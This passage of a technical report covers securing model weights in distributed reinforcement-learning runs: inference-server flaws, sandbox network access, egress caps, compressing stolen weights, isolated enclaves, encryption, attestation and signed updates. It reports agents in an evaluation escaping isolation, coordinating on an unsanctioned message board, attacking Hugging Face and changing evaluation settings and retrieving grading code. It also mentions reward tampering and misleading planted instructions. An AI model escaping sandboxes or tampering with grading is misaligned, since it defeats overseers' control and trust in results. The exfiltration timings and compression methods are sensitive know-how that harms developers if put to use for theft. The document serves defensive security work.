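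There is less evidence of real attacks. OpenCVE recorded a proof-of-concept exploit for the weight-theft flaw, but no active exploitation. It made that record within days of the flaw's publication, and a laboratory that lost weights this way might not notice or might keep quiet. Still, the flaws show that network access to a badly configured inference server can be enough to steal weights.

### Requests from sandboxes

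RL gives the model itself a way to reach these interfaces. During agentic training, the model writes code and runs it in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain the code's effects. The rollout worker must exchange text with the sandbox thousands of times. In some designs a controller relays the messages, while in others the agent program runs inside the sandbox and calls the inference engine directly.

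The direct design is risky with vLLM because text generation and weight control share a port. A sandbox that can request text from the engine can also reach the weight-update endpoints, unless a filter between them blocks those requests. The content of a request can also be dangerous. One of the SGLang flaws that CERT/CC reported let a user submit an image address that made the server read local files or contact internal services. The vLLM project warns of the same risk and lets operators restrict which sites the engine can fetch images from.

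vLLM's optional code interpreter shows how easily a sandbox can have too much access. It runs the model's Python code in a Docker container, which by default inherits the host's network configuration. Code inside may therefore be able to contact other machines on the local network, PyTorch's unprotected ports, and the cloud provider's metadata service, which often hands out credentials. vLLM describes the tool as a reference implementation and recommends a stricter sandbox for production.

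Model-written code can attack these services without a human attacker. A web page or file in the environment might contain instructions that mislead the model. RL also rewards whatever raises the score, so a model that can reach the scoring program may learn to interfere with it. The model is less likely to steal weights deliberately than to tamper with tests, because copying weights would rarely help with a maths problem or a coding task. But a network path that allows tampering with tests may also allow the weights to be copied.

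OpenAI's agents broke through this kind of isolation in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scoring worked. According to an OpenAI statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changing evaluation settings and retrieving private grading code.

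The incident is strong evidence that a sandbox should not be the only barrier between an agent and the machines that hold the weights, even though it was not a weight theft and happened during an evaluation rather than training. The agents built on one another's discoveries, so a weakness that one agent found could help many others. A large RL run has far more agents than that evaluation did and runs them for weeks.

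### Narrowing the access

The most useful measure is to put control messages and weight transfers on a separate network that sandboxes and ordinary users cannot reach. This would keep outsiders from exploiting almost every flaw in the table, including those without a patch, and it takes some configuration work but no GPU time. The vLLM project recommends an isolated network for its machines and a firewall that admits outside traffic only to the API port. These steps don't fully protect the inference engine, because the API port also accepts control messages.

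Operators can close that gap with a reverse proxy, a program that receives all requests and forwards only those on an approved list. Sandboxes could then request only text. The trainer would use a different entrance, and the firewall would have to stop sandboxes from bypassing the proxy. Where the engine fetches weights from a bucket, a small program on the worker could also accept only a version number and fill in the bucket's name itself. An intruder who stole the control password could then load an old version of the weights, but could not supply their own.

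Network separation does little against someone who already controls a rollout worker, since that machine has to be on the transfer network. With mutual authentication, each side of a connection proves its identity with a certificate, so the trainer can refuse commands from a rollout worker, which should only receive weights. Ray supports certificates for joining a cluster, but they don't restrict what a member can do. Putting trainers and rollout workers in separate Ray clusters would help more, though teams that synchronize weights through Ray would have to rebuild the synchronization. NCCL and RDMA traffic needs protection at a lower level, through encryption or the network hardware.

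Minimal software images, which contain only the packages a machine needs, remove some flaws altogether. A rollout worker for a text model does not need SGLang's multimodal server, a code interpreter or most plug-ins. Operators can turn off SGLang's pickle setting and give vLLM an explicit list of plug-ins to load. They should also keep vLLM's cache directories private, because it loads compiled code from them without checking whether anyone has changed it.

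## Limits on outgoing data and why weight synchronization strains them

An intruder who controls a rollout worker still has to get the weights out of the data centre. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time, restricts that transfer however the intruder got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on text compression, argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB of anything. A terabyte of weights takes about 20 seconds to send at 400 gigabits per second, the speed of one GPU's network card. Under a cap of 10 megabits per second, it takes about nine days, which gives defenders time to notice.

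The cap works best when little legitimate data has to leave. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) modelled the theft of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model from a chat service. They assumed that the thief controls 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, and that stolen data can make up a tenth of that text. Their formula gives 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, to extract the full weights. A cap is much harder to apply to RL with separate training and inference pools, because the weights themselves have to move from one pool to the other.

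### RAND's advice and Anthropic's controls

RAND's narrow interfaces and hardware output limits work for a program that sends a prompt and gets text back, because that connection can be kept too narrow to carry the weights. But a rollout worker has to receive the weights to do its job, so these limits don't suit weight synchronization.

Anthropic announced egress limits in *Activating ASL3 Protections* in May 2025. Its security systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use that could be a theft of weights. The company called the limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until it would be very difficult to steal weights undetected, even for an attacker who had broken into much of its infrastructure. To set the limits, staff also had to find out what data was leaving their systems. In a longer report on the same measures, Anthropic described the limits as more experimental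 than its other controls, and as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection if that became necessary.

Anthropic's limits on outgoing data were still in place in February 2026, when it listed them in a risk report as a way to make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It has not published the size of the limits or whether they apply to any RL traffic. The security programme that includes them still did not cover capable state attackers.

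### A cap that admits deltas also admits the model

Suppose the trainer is inside the protected network and the rollout workers are outside. After each step the trainer sends out a delta equal to a fraction *f* of the model. A cap just high enough for the deltas would let out a full copy in 1/*f* steps. If each step takes time *τ*, the minimum time for a theft is

T = τ / f

In the sample setup in Fireworks' *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, *f* is 1.98%, so a full copy takes about 50 steps, or 4.2 hours at an assumed five minutes per step. That step time is realistic, since the GLM-5.2 run in RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* had a median of 263 seconds. The 4.2 hours is a calculated figure, and nobody has reported such a theft. The cap would have to be about 0.58 gigabits per second, 58 times the 10-megabit cap in the example above.

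The table varies both assumptions.

| Traffic per step, as a share of the model | Steps for a full copy | Time with five-minute steps | Time with one-hour steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (roughly what Cursor's written report implies) | 200 | 17 hours | 8.3 days |
| 1.98% (Fireworks' average delta) | 50 | 4.2 hours | 2.1 days |
| 5% (Dzhulgakov's spoken estimate for Composer 2) | 20 | 1.7 hours | 20 hours |
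| 6% (Fireworks' deltas plus full snapshots) | 17 | 1.4 hours | 17 hours |

The last row is the most realistic for Fireworks' set-up, because new workers need full snapshots as well as deltas. Another Fireworks post, *Why Building Mega Clusters Is Wrong*, says a delta is typically 3 to 5% of the model's size, with a full snapshot sent every 25 steps. That averages 7 to 9% of the model per step, and a cap high enough to allow it would also let a full copy of the weights leave in about an hour. An operator could set a lower cap by sending snapshots separately and having a person approve each one.

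These times assume that the thief can use the whole cap. If the cap has no spare room, the stolen data displaces the deltas, the rollout workers fall behind, and an engineer will probably investigate. In practice, though, caps need spare room because deltas vary in size and failed uploads must be repeated. If an operator sets the cap at twice the average delta, a thief has enough spare capacity to steal the weights in 4.2 hours without delaying any updates.

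A thief who already has an older version needs much less capacity. If the copy matches a version the trainer sent out, the thief can keep it current with only the later deltas, which are about 2% of the model per step. In Cursor's case the starting model was public, so even a thief who had stolen nothing would have had a head start.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

A thief can compress the weights before sending them, and can compress them more than an engineer would. An engineer needs a model that runs well immediately, but a thief can repair a damaged copy later with some extra training.

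Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained the compressed model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the number used to train the original. It scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5% for the original. They describe the compression as 16-fold, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

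The method shrinks a checkpoint less if the checkpoint is already compact. Hugging Face notes that Fireworks' checkpoint uses eight bits per weight, so the method would shrink it about sevenfold. Stealing it would then take about seven steps, or 36 minutes, instead of 4.2 hours.

That may be too pessimistic. The small model lost more of its ability to predict text than its exam score suggests. Its loss (lower is better) rose from 3.28 to 3.69. Qwen2-7B, which Brown and colleagues repaired with only 50 million tokens, fell from 70.5% to 65.5% on MMLU at three bits per weight and to 48.5% at one and a half. A thief who compressed the weights only to three bits each would need about 1.6 hours. An exam is also a poor test of the long agentic tasks that RL teaches, and performance on those might fall more.

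It could also be too optimistic, because larger models seem to compress better. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B's weights changed very little when compressed to 0.1 bits each, a 160-fold reduction. A trillion-parameter model compressed that far would fit inside one of Fireworks' deltas. However, they measured only the error in the weights and did not test how well the compressed model performed on any task. A factor of three to seven seems a sensible planning assumption for an eight-bit checkpoint, with some chance that the true factor is much higher.

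Compression also weakens the cap on the chat service. With 32-fold compression, the theft takes about six months instead of 16 years. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected rises from about 0.25% to 83%. Developers can do little to make weights less compressible. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, and it became only 3 to 10% harder to compress.

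### The SL5 standard's answer

The strictest published answer is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft that turns RAND's highest security level into specific requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants leading developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though that doesn't mean either company endorses it.

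The design has two kinds of zone. The outer one, the SL5 network, has no connection to outside networks but can span several sites over encrypted links. It contains weight enclaves, which isolate the machines that have direct access to protected weights. Training and inference both take place in enclaves, which run only approved and signed code. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave, so the limit should hold even if an intruder controls the software undetected.

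Three rules affect RL directly:

- Each enclave has to be in a single physical facility.
- Enclaves at different facilities may not have a direct network connection.
- Any transfer too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that staff carry from one site to another.

Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites "may prove infeasible" under these rules, or may need very different methods. Their one speculative example is a form of distributed RL in which sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media. At five minutes per step, a trainer makes 288 updates a day, so rollout workers that received their weights by courier would be hundreds of updates behind, compared with one or two in most current runs. Courier deliveries therefore couldn't simply replace the deltas, and the sites would have to do much more of the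 training on their own.

The outbound limit also assumes, as the draft states, that the protected model is much larger than whatever has to leave the enclave. If it isn't, the developer needs other controls. Deltas break this assumption because, over a 1,000-step run at Fireworks' average delta size, they would total about 20 times the size of the model.

Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how high the limit should be, or whether any long-distance link can be secure against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If such links prove safe enough, a later version might allow deltas between sites.

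The rules are less of an obstacle when RL runs in one building. The trainers and rollout workers can share an enclave and use the fastest transfer methods, because nothing they send each other crosses its boundary. Thiergart and colleagues recommend putting systems that exchange a lot of data in the same enclave. The main drawback is that the developer needs one site big enough for both and can't use spare GPUs at other sites.

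Anthropic has tested how practical such isolation would be. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), after early discussions the company doubted in May that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, had begun putting some of the controls into production, and planned to run inference systems in isolated environments soon. The original plan, in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), included "green lines", limited remote connections into the isolated network. Most of the work went into finding out how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and Anthropic has not published the answer. The change since May is a modest sign that isolation is feasible for inference, but the company has not announced a plan to isolate RL training.

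### What comes back with the rollouts

Rollout workers also send data to the trainer, and in some designs that traffic crosses a boundary too. For each token, the trainer usually needs the token's ID and the probability that the worker's model assigned to the token. The trainer uses this probability to correct for staleness. At four bytes each, the two values take eight bytes per token.

Mixture-of-experts models often need a third item, a record of which experts the inference engine used for each token. Without it, small numerical differences between the engine and the trainer can send the same token to different experts, and the trainer would then adjust parts of the model that had no role in producing the answer. In a technique called routing replay, the trainer reuses the engine's recorded choices. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls this the most important change for keeping RL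 stable in this kind of model, and describes sending the records in the same batch as the token IDs.

The records are large. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on RL training methods, gives the size for a batch as

M = N × T × L × K × b

where *N* is the number of answers, *T* the stored length of each in tokens, *L* the number of mixture-of-experts layers, *K* the number of experts chosen per token in each layer, and *b* the bytes per record. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers and uses eight experts in each. With four-byte records, that comes to 1,536 bytes per token, or 192 times as much as the token's ID and probability together.

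The next table applies these sizes to a batch of 512 answers of 32,000 tokens each, about 16.4 million tokens. It compares each kind of traffic with Fireworks' 1,024 GiB checkpoint and gives the minimum time a full copy would need to leave under a cap just large enough for that traffic. The times are calculated for five-minute steps.

| Traffic | Per step | Time for a full copy | With sevenfold compression |
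|---|---|---|---|
| All the text, at about four bytes per token | 66 MB | 58 days | 8.4 days |
| Token IDs and probabilities | 131 MB | 29 days | 4.2 days |
| Routing records, four bytes each | 25 GB | 3.6 hours | 31 minutes |
| Routing records, one byte each | 6.3 GB | 15 hours | 2.1 hours |
| One delta | 22 GB | 4.2 hours | 36 minutes |

The routing records are slightly larger than the delta, so a cap that allows them is no tighter than one that allows weight updates. A trillion-parameter model would probably have more layers than Qwen3-30B-A3B, and therefore larger records. But if the model has at most 256 experts, one byte is enough to identify each, so engineers could easily cut the records to a quarter of their size. They could also turn off routing replay, at the risk of less stable training.

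Unlike the size of a delta, rollout traffic grows with the number of rollouts, so doubling the batch would double every row except the last. In the largest runs, the returning data could therefore be a bigger problem for an egress limit than the weights.

### Where to draw the boundary

The narrowest boundary surrounds only the trainers. Deltas have to leave it, as does a full snapshot whenever a new worker needs one. Rollouts come in, so they don't count towards an outbound cap. A thief inside the boundary could get a full copy out in hours. Worse, every replica outside the boundary has a complete copy that the cap doesn't protect. Cursor's run had this layout, with Fireworks running the inference. A cap around the trainers would have guarded the copy that is hardest to collect anyway, so most of the protection would have had to come from Fireworks.

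Putting the trainers and rollout workers inside one boundary is much better. Deltas, probabilities and routing records stay inside, and only the text for the sandboxes has to leave. The sandboxes can be outside the boundary because they never need the weights. In Miles, for example, each coding task has its own sandbox, where tests also grade the work. By the estimate above, under a cap just large enough for the text, a full copy of the weights would take 58 days to leave, and a compressed copy would take 8.4 days.

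A bigger run would need a higher cap. A million rollouts a day, each with 32,000 tokens, produce 128 GB of text, and at that cap a compressed copy of the weights could leave in little more than a day. But much of a long rollout is reasoning that the sandbox doesn't need, or output that came from the sandbox. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text compresses much better than weights, so a defender can compress the text and lower the cap. If a fifth of the tokens have to leave and compression shrinks them fourfold, the cap falls to 6.4 GB a day and a compressed copy of the weights takes about 25 days to leave.

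Both works also propose a more drastic step, in which the strongest model sends only short answers or plans to a weaker model outside, and the weaker model does the rest. This suits a deployed model better than one in training, because RL has to score what the model itself did in the sandbox.

Even with a tight cap, an intruder on an inference server could hide stolen data in ordinary-looking text. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) conclude in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that checking the server's output against a trusted copy of the model can narrow this channel but not close it.

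A boundary around both pools must also enclose everything else that holds weights, including saved checkpoints and any separate evaluation machines. One forgotten backup to outside storage would either exceed the limit or force the operator to raise it.

The third option joins several guarded sites with dedicated links. The links carry deltas in one direction and rollouts in the other, which requires caps so loose that a full copy of the weights could pass through within hours. But each link leads only to another guarded site. To get the weights out, a thief would have to tap a link, which encryption is meant to prevent, or get past the tight cap on a site's traffic to the outside world. That cap can be nearly as low as in the single-site design, because each site sends only sandbox text outside.

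This arrangement lets a developer use GPUs in several places and keep most of the benefit of egress limits. It requires every site to meet the same standard, since a thief will choose the weakest. It also conflicts with the SL5 draft, which forbids direct connections between enclaves. Joined sites look like a reasonable compromise for a developer that mainly worries about criminals and ordinary insiders, but a single site is safer against a state.

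### Rules for each destination, and alarms

Operators can set a separate limit on outgoing data for each destination, because a single cap treats a delta sent to the weight bucket the same as a terabyte sent to an unknown server. The weight bucket might be allowed 25 GiB per step, the sandboxes a few hundred megabytes, and every other address close to nothing. An intruder would then have to send the weights through a channel that leads to the developer's own systems, and would still need a way to retrieve them from there.

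Anthropic's February 2026 list includes two controls that could support such rules. One prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. For a weight bucket, the rule has to name the exact bucket or account, because a thief can rent storage from the same cloud provider. The other control rejects requests for sensitive resources from outside approved networks, even if the password or token is valid. In delta systems, where a stolen storage token is a serious danger, this would block a thief who uses the token from outside those networks. With outsourced rollouts, the approved networks include the supplier's, so the protection also depends on the supplier's security.

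Alarms can be more precise than caps because synchronization is regular. The trainer produces one delta per step, and its exact size is known. A separate monitor can compare that size with the number of bytes that left. If the monitor allows a 10% excess, a thief needs 42 hours to steal a full copy of the weights, or about six hours for a compressed one. At 1%, those times rise to 17.5 days and 2.5 days. The monitor should also keep a running total for each destination, since a slow theft may not look unusual in any single step.

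This comparison fails if the intruder controls the trainer and can make it report false sizes. As a second check, each rollout worker can rebuild the model and compare it with a checksum, so that stolen data sent in place of a real delta would cause an error. Extra data attached to a real delta might not cause one, so the workers should also reject any file with unexpected contents.

Anthropic now signs all the token traffic inside its systems to detect tampering. An egress filter could use similar signatures to block data that didn't come from an approved model server, but this wouldn't stop an intruder who controls such a server.

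If all of this fails, a watermark can help trace the leak. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer of a model, enough to record where and when a copy was made. Adding the label took a tenth of a second on one GPU, and it survived further training, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. In RL, giving each site its own label would make its copy differ slightly from the trainer's. A checksum of the whole model would then fail unless the software allowed for the label. Later deltas could also gradually overwrite the label.

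## Encrypting updates and verifying the machines that receive them

Egress limits slow a thief who can already read the weights. Encryption can keep the weights unreadable everywhere except on the machines that need them. Attestation, which is hardware-signed evidence of which device and software are running, lets a developer check each machine before giving it a key. Encryption and attestation matter most when updates cross a network or a site that the developer doesn't control, as in Cursor's run.

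### One update along a protected path

Suppose the trainer has finished version 101 of a model and needs to send the delta to rollout workers through a storage bucket. None of the RL systems described so far combines all of the following steps, but the parts exist separately.

1. The trainer compresses the delta and encrypts it with a new random key. Compression has to come first, because encrypted data looks random and won't shrink.
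2. The trainer signs a manifest with the version number and a hash (a short fingerprint) of each file. It uploads everything to the bucket and gives the key to a key service.
3. A rollout worker asks for the key. The key service sends it a random number, and the worker's hardware signs a report that includes this number and describes the device, firmware and software. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
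4. The key service compares the report with its list of approved machines and software. If they match, it encrypts the key so that only that worker's protected memory can open it.
5. The worker downloads the delta, checks the signature, decrypts the file inside protected memory and applies it.

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the delta | Reading by the storage provider, by someone tapping the network, or with a stolen storage token | Theft from the trainer or a worker |
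| Signing the manifest | Forgery or alteration on the way | A hijacked trainer, which can sign anything |
| Attestation | Unknown machines and altered software | Flaws in approved software; reports forged with stolen hardware keys |
| Key release | Access by any machine that fails the checks | A hijacked key service; keys already released |
| Decryption in protected memory | Reading by the host's operating system or a cloud administrator | An intruder in the program that uses the weights; advanced physical attacks |

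Companies already sell some of these parts. Fortanix (2025) announced a product with NVIDIA that, after attestation, releases keys from a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. A proposed standard called the Weight Custody Manifest would tie a model's weights to approved hardware, but Pogorelec (2026) notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. In the largest deployment of this kind, which protects users' data, Apple is extending its Private Cloud Compute service to Google Cloud with NVIDIA's confidential computing, which lets a system verify a server before sending it anything sensitive.

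### Which links are encrypted today

NCCL does not encrypt network traffic by default, according to the *Setup* page of NVIDIA's NCCL documentation. An operator can build NCCL with support for TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most websites, and give every process in the job the same secret key. NCCL then stops with an error if it can't encrypt. A process also needs the key to take part in NCCL's own coordination, which partly makes up for the missing passwords described earlier.

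TLS covers only what NCCL sends over ordinary TCP connections. It does not cover RDMA or NVLink, which carry the weights in fast clusters. TLS can be more useful between data centres, because the NCCL jobs that NVIDIA supports across sites typically use RDMA within each site and TCP between them. NVIDIA also supports jobs that use RDMA throughout, and TLS would not cover the weights in those jobs.

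RDMA runs over InfiniBand or Ethernet, and neither version encrypts data by default. The access keys for a machine's memory are also sent unencrypted with the requests, so someone who taps the link could read both the keys and the weights.

Transfers to and from an object store normally use HTTPS, and the large cloud providers encrypt stored files. But the provider decrypts the files for anyone with a valid token, so anyone who steals a token can get readable weights. To prevent this, the trainer must encrypt the weights before uploading them.

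| Link | Encrypted by default? | Available protection |
|---|---|---|
| NCCL over TCP | No | TLS 1.3, with one key per job |
| RDMA over Ethernet | No | Encryption in the network cards |
| RDMA over InfiniBand | No | Encryption by the software before sending, or separate encryption devices |
| CPU to GPU | No | Confidential computing mode |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | No | Confidential computing mode on Blackwell and later chips |
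| Object store | Usually, on the way and in storage | Encryption by the trainer before upload |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that networks between AI chips lack the inspection points that ordinary security standards assume, which leaves few places to catch an attacker inside a cluster. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system, with strong controls on who can read or change the files.

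### Encryption in network cards

Encrypting a fast cluster's traffic takes many processor cores. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) puts the limit for one core at 13.9 GB per second with AES-GCM, a standard encryption method. At that rate, a 50 GB/s network card would need nearly four cores, and a machine with eight such cards would need about 29.

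Modern network cards can encrypt Ethernet traffic, including RDMA, themselves. They use either IPsec, which can protect data all the way from one machine to another, or MACsec, which protects each cable separately and leaves the data readable inside switches. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports NVIDIA's figure of up to 800 gigabits per second for encryption on its newest systems. That figure is the manufacturer's maximum and doesn't show how much encryption slows a weight transfer.

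This encryption protects the weights only on the cable, because the receiving card decrypts them before writing them to memory, where an intruder on that machine can read them. For links between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

Confidential computing protects the weights while a machine is using them. The program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with keys that the host's operating system never has. This protection can extend to NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs if the CPU supports Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.

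*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the GPU's startup sequence. The GPU accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA. Its driver agrees on a secret key with the GPU, attestation follows, and only then can programs use the GPU. Everything that passes between CPU and GPU is encrypted, and the GPU blocks the server's remote-management chip from reading customers' data.

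On Hopper machines, eight GPUs can share one confidential virtual machine, but NVLink traffic between them is left unencrypted for speed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the design by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, points out that someone able to intercept those links could read or alter the data. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, also for up to eight GPUs.

Some models need more than eight GPUs per replica. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has 183 GB of usable memory, so eight of them hold 1,464 GB. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.2 fits at about 800 GB, but Kimi K3 would need 2.8 TB, which takes at least two eight-GPU machines.

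Traffic between machines is the biggest obstacle to weight synchronization. In confidential mode on current systems, a network card cannot read or write GPU memory directly, which rules out the fastest transfer methods. According to Asad and Grunseid, the data has to go from the first GPU to its CPU, then to the second GPU's CPU, and then to the second GPU.

The encrypted path between a CPU and a GPU is slow. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second for large transfers in one test. They also report 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 without confidential computing, and don't explain why the two encrypted speeds differ. In the GLM-5.2 run, each inference GPU received about 110 GB per update. At the encrypted speeds, that would take 11 to 31 seconds, or 4 to 11% of a 4.5-minute training step, instead of about 2.4 seconds.

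Deltas suit this slow path much better. If eight GPUs split a 22 GB delta, each receives less than 3 GB, which takes under a second even at the lower speed. This saving requires the engine to apply the delta on the GPU. Hugging Face's loader rebuilds complete tensors in CPU memory first, and since nearly every tensor contains at least one change, almost the whole model would still cross the slow path.

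### The measured slowdown

| Source | Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on Blackwell, well configured | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on one GPU, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight GPUs in BF16 | 10–13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight GPUs in FP8 | 24% |

Other measurements agree about inference but less well about training. NVIDIA reports inference at up to 98% of normal speed. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) found almost no slowdown in the GPU's calculations and, like Asad and Grunseid, traced the slowdown to traffic between CPU and GPU. Tinfoil (2026) found that training performance fell by 18 to 32% and delays between tokens grew by 1% to over 100%, depending on software and load. All of these companies sell confidential computing or products built on it, so their agreement about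 where the slowdown arises is better evidence than any single percentage.

Much of the inference slowdown is avoidable. SGLang normally copies each new token to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. When Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a background worker, the performance loss on a single GPU fell from over a third to under 1%. The slowdown from encrypting NVLink, however, comes from the hardware.

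The slowdown is smallest for long answers, which suits reasoning models. In one set of tests by Asad and Grunseid, it fell from 14.4% with 256-token answers to 1.1% with 2,048-token answers. The main delay comes from encrypted traffic while the model reads the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that delay over more tokens. Agents that make many brief tool calls could have a slowdown closer to the higher figure.

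The overhead for a whole run may be modest. If five GPUs generate rollouts for every one that trains, as in Alibaba's run, slowdowns of 3% in generation and 13% in training would together require about 5% more GPUs, not counting the slower synchronization. An operator could also protect only the rollout workers, which lose less speed and are more exposed, especially when another company runs them.

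### Newer systems

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Seventy H100s would have barely enough memory to hold Kimi K3 in BF16, and Rubin GPUs have more memory, so one protected rack could hold a complete replica of a model that size. Tech Edition lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

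Updates still have to reach the rack. A standard called TDISP would let a network card join the GPU's protected area, and Asad and Grunseid expect this to bring back direct transfers into GPU memory. TDISP was not yet available on their test system in June 2026. That month, an NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) covered confidential computing across several machines and the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. If confidential computing across machines works at full speed, operators will mostly not have to choose between fast sharded transfer and protected memory.

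In October 2026 NVIDIA also introduced Confidential Bare Metal. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) describes it as a way for frontier developers to run sensitive work on dedicated servers at other companies. This is close to what a developer with outsourced rollouts needs.

### Physical attacks and false evidence

Confidential computing protects least well against a cloud provider's technicians, who can touch the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur include basic physical attacks, such as placing a listening device on a memory bus, among the threats NVIDIA's design should stop. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks and attempts to shut the system down.

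In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses cheap equipment on the memory bus of recent servers. They recovered the secret keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can forge a report that makes an unprotected machine look protected, and a key service that accepts the report will send that machine the keys that decrypt the weights. NVIDIA's design relies on the CPU's report as well as the GPU's, so the attack undermines GPU protection too.

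Each machine has its own hardware identity, so a key service can limit the damage by accepting only machines that the developer has individually listed. A thief would then have to attack a listed machine instead of any machine of the same type. Locked racks and inspections then also help protect the weights.

Side channels let an attacker infer information from timing, power use or radio signals, without direct access to the data. For this reason, NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters and fine-grained timers in confidential mode, which makes software harder to tune. For the highest security level, Thiergart and colleagues also call for shielded racks.

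They identify two further gaps in current chips. Blackwell depends on the CPU to isolate the GPU's memory and verify code, so a successful attack on the CPU exposes the GPU. An attacker may also be able to leak the weights by combining operations that are each allowed on their own. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips, addresses both gaps by removing the need to trust the CPU and by attesting the sequence of tasks.

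Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious administrator or a hacker who controls the host, but poorly against a state with access to the building. It also doesn't protect against flaws in the inference software, because a worker running approved but vulnerable software still passes attestation, and an intruder who gets into that software can see the decrypted weights.

### Forged and replayed updates

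An attacker who alters an update can steer training, because the trainer reinforces whichever of the altered model's answers score well. The attacker might install a model that solves coding tasks correctly but hides a weakness in the code that the tests don't check for. Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, reports a demonstration by NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium in which an attack on the infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without being visible to ordinary security tools. Eclypsium sells products that defend against such attacks.

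The trainer has one defence against altered models because it already compares the probabilities that workers report with its own to correct for staleness. A badly altered model would produce large differences, but a small, targeted change might not, and a hijacked worker could report false probabilities.

A checksum catches accidental damage to a file, but it doesn't prove who made the file, because an attacker who replaces the file can replace the checksum too. Encryption with a shared key is better, because AES-GCM adds a tag that only someone with the key can produce. But every worker has that key, so a hijacked worker could pose as the trainer. NCCL's job-wide key has the same weakness. Digital signatures avoid it because only the trainer has the private key needed to sign, and workers have a public key that can only check signatures.

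The signed manifest for version *n* could contain

m_n = (run, n, H(m_(n−1)), H(files), H(W_n), expiry)

where *H* is a hash function and *W_n* the complete model after the update. Each manifest includes the hash of the one before it, so together they form a chain. A worker accepts an update only if it comes from the right run and follows the version the worker already has. The systems of Peng and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues make similar checks against accidental mismatches, and a signature extends them to deliberate ones.

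The chain also protects a running worker against replay, in which an attacker resends a genuine old update. A worker that has just restarted is more vulnerable because it doesn't know which version is current. An attacker who controls its connection could give it an old anchor with a valid signature and hide everything newer. The worker should therefore ask the key service for a signed statement of the latest version, again with a fresh random number.

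Signatures are harder to use with direct memory transfers. An RDMA write changes the worker's memory before any program can check the new data, and the completion counters that Licker and colleagues use show only that the expected number of writes arrived. Because no worker GPU has the whole model, the trainer would have to sign a separate hash for each shard, and each GPU would have to check its shard before generation resumes. If workers convert the weights to FP8 after arrival, they must calculate the hash before the conversion. A failed check leaves the worker without a usable model, because the new bytes have already overwritten the old ones.

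When replicas pass weights to each other, as in WeightBridge, encrypting the connection proves only which neighbour sent the data, so each replica must forward the trainer's signature with the weights.

### Keys for workers that come and go

Using a new key for every version limits what a stolen key can decrypt. The extra work is small. With five-minute steps, the key service would answer about one request every six seconds for 48 rollout machines, or about one a second for the roughly 310 machines in a run like Alibaba's.

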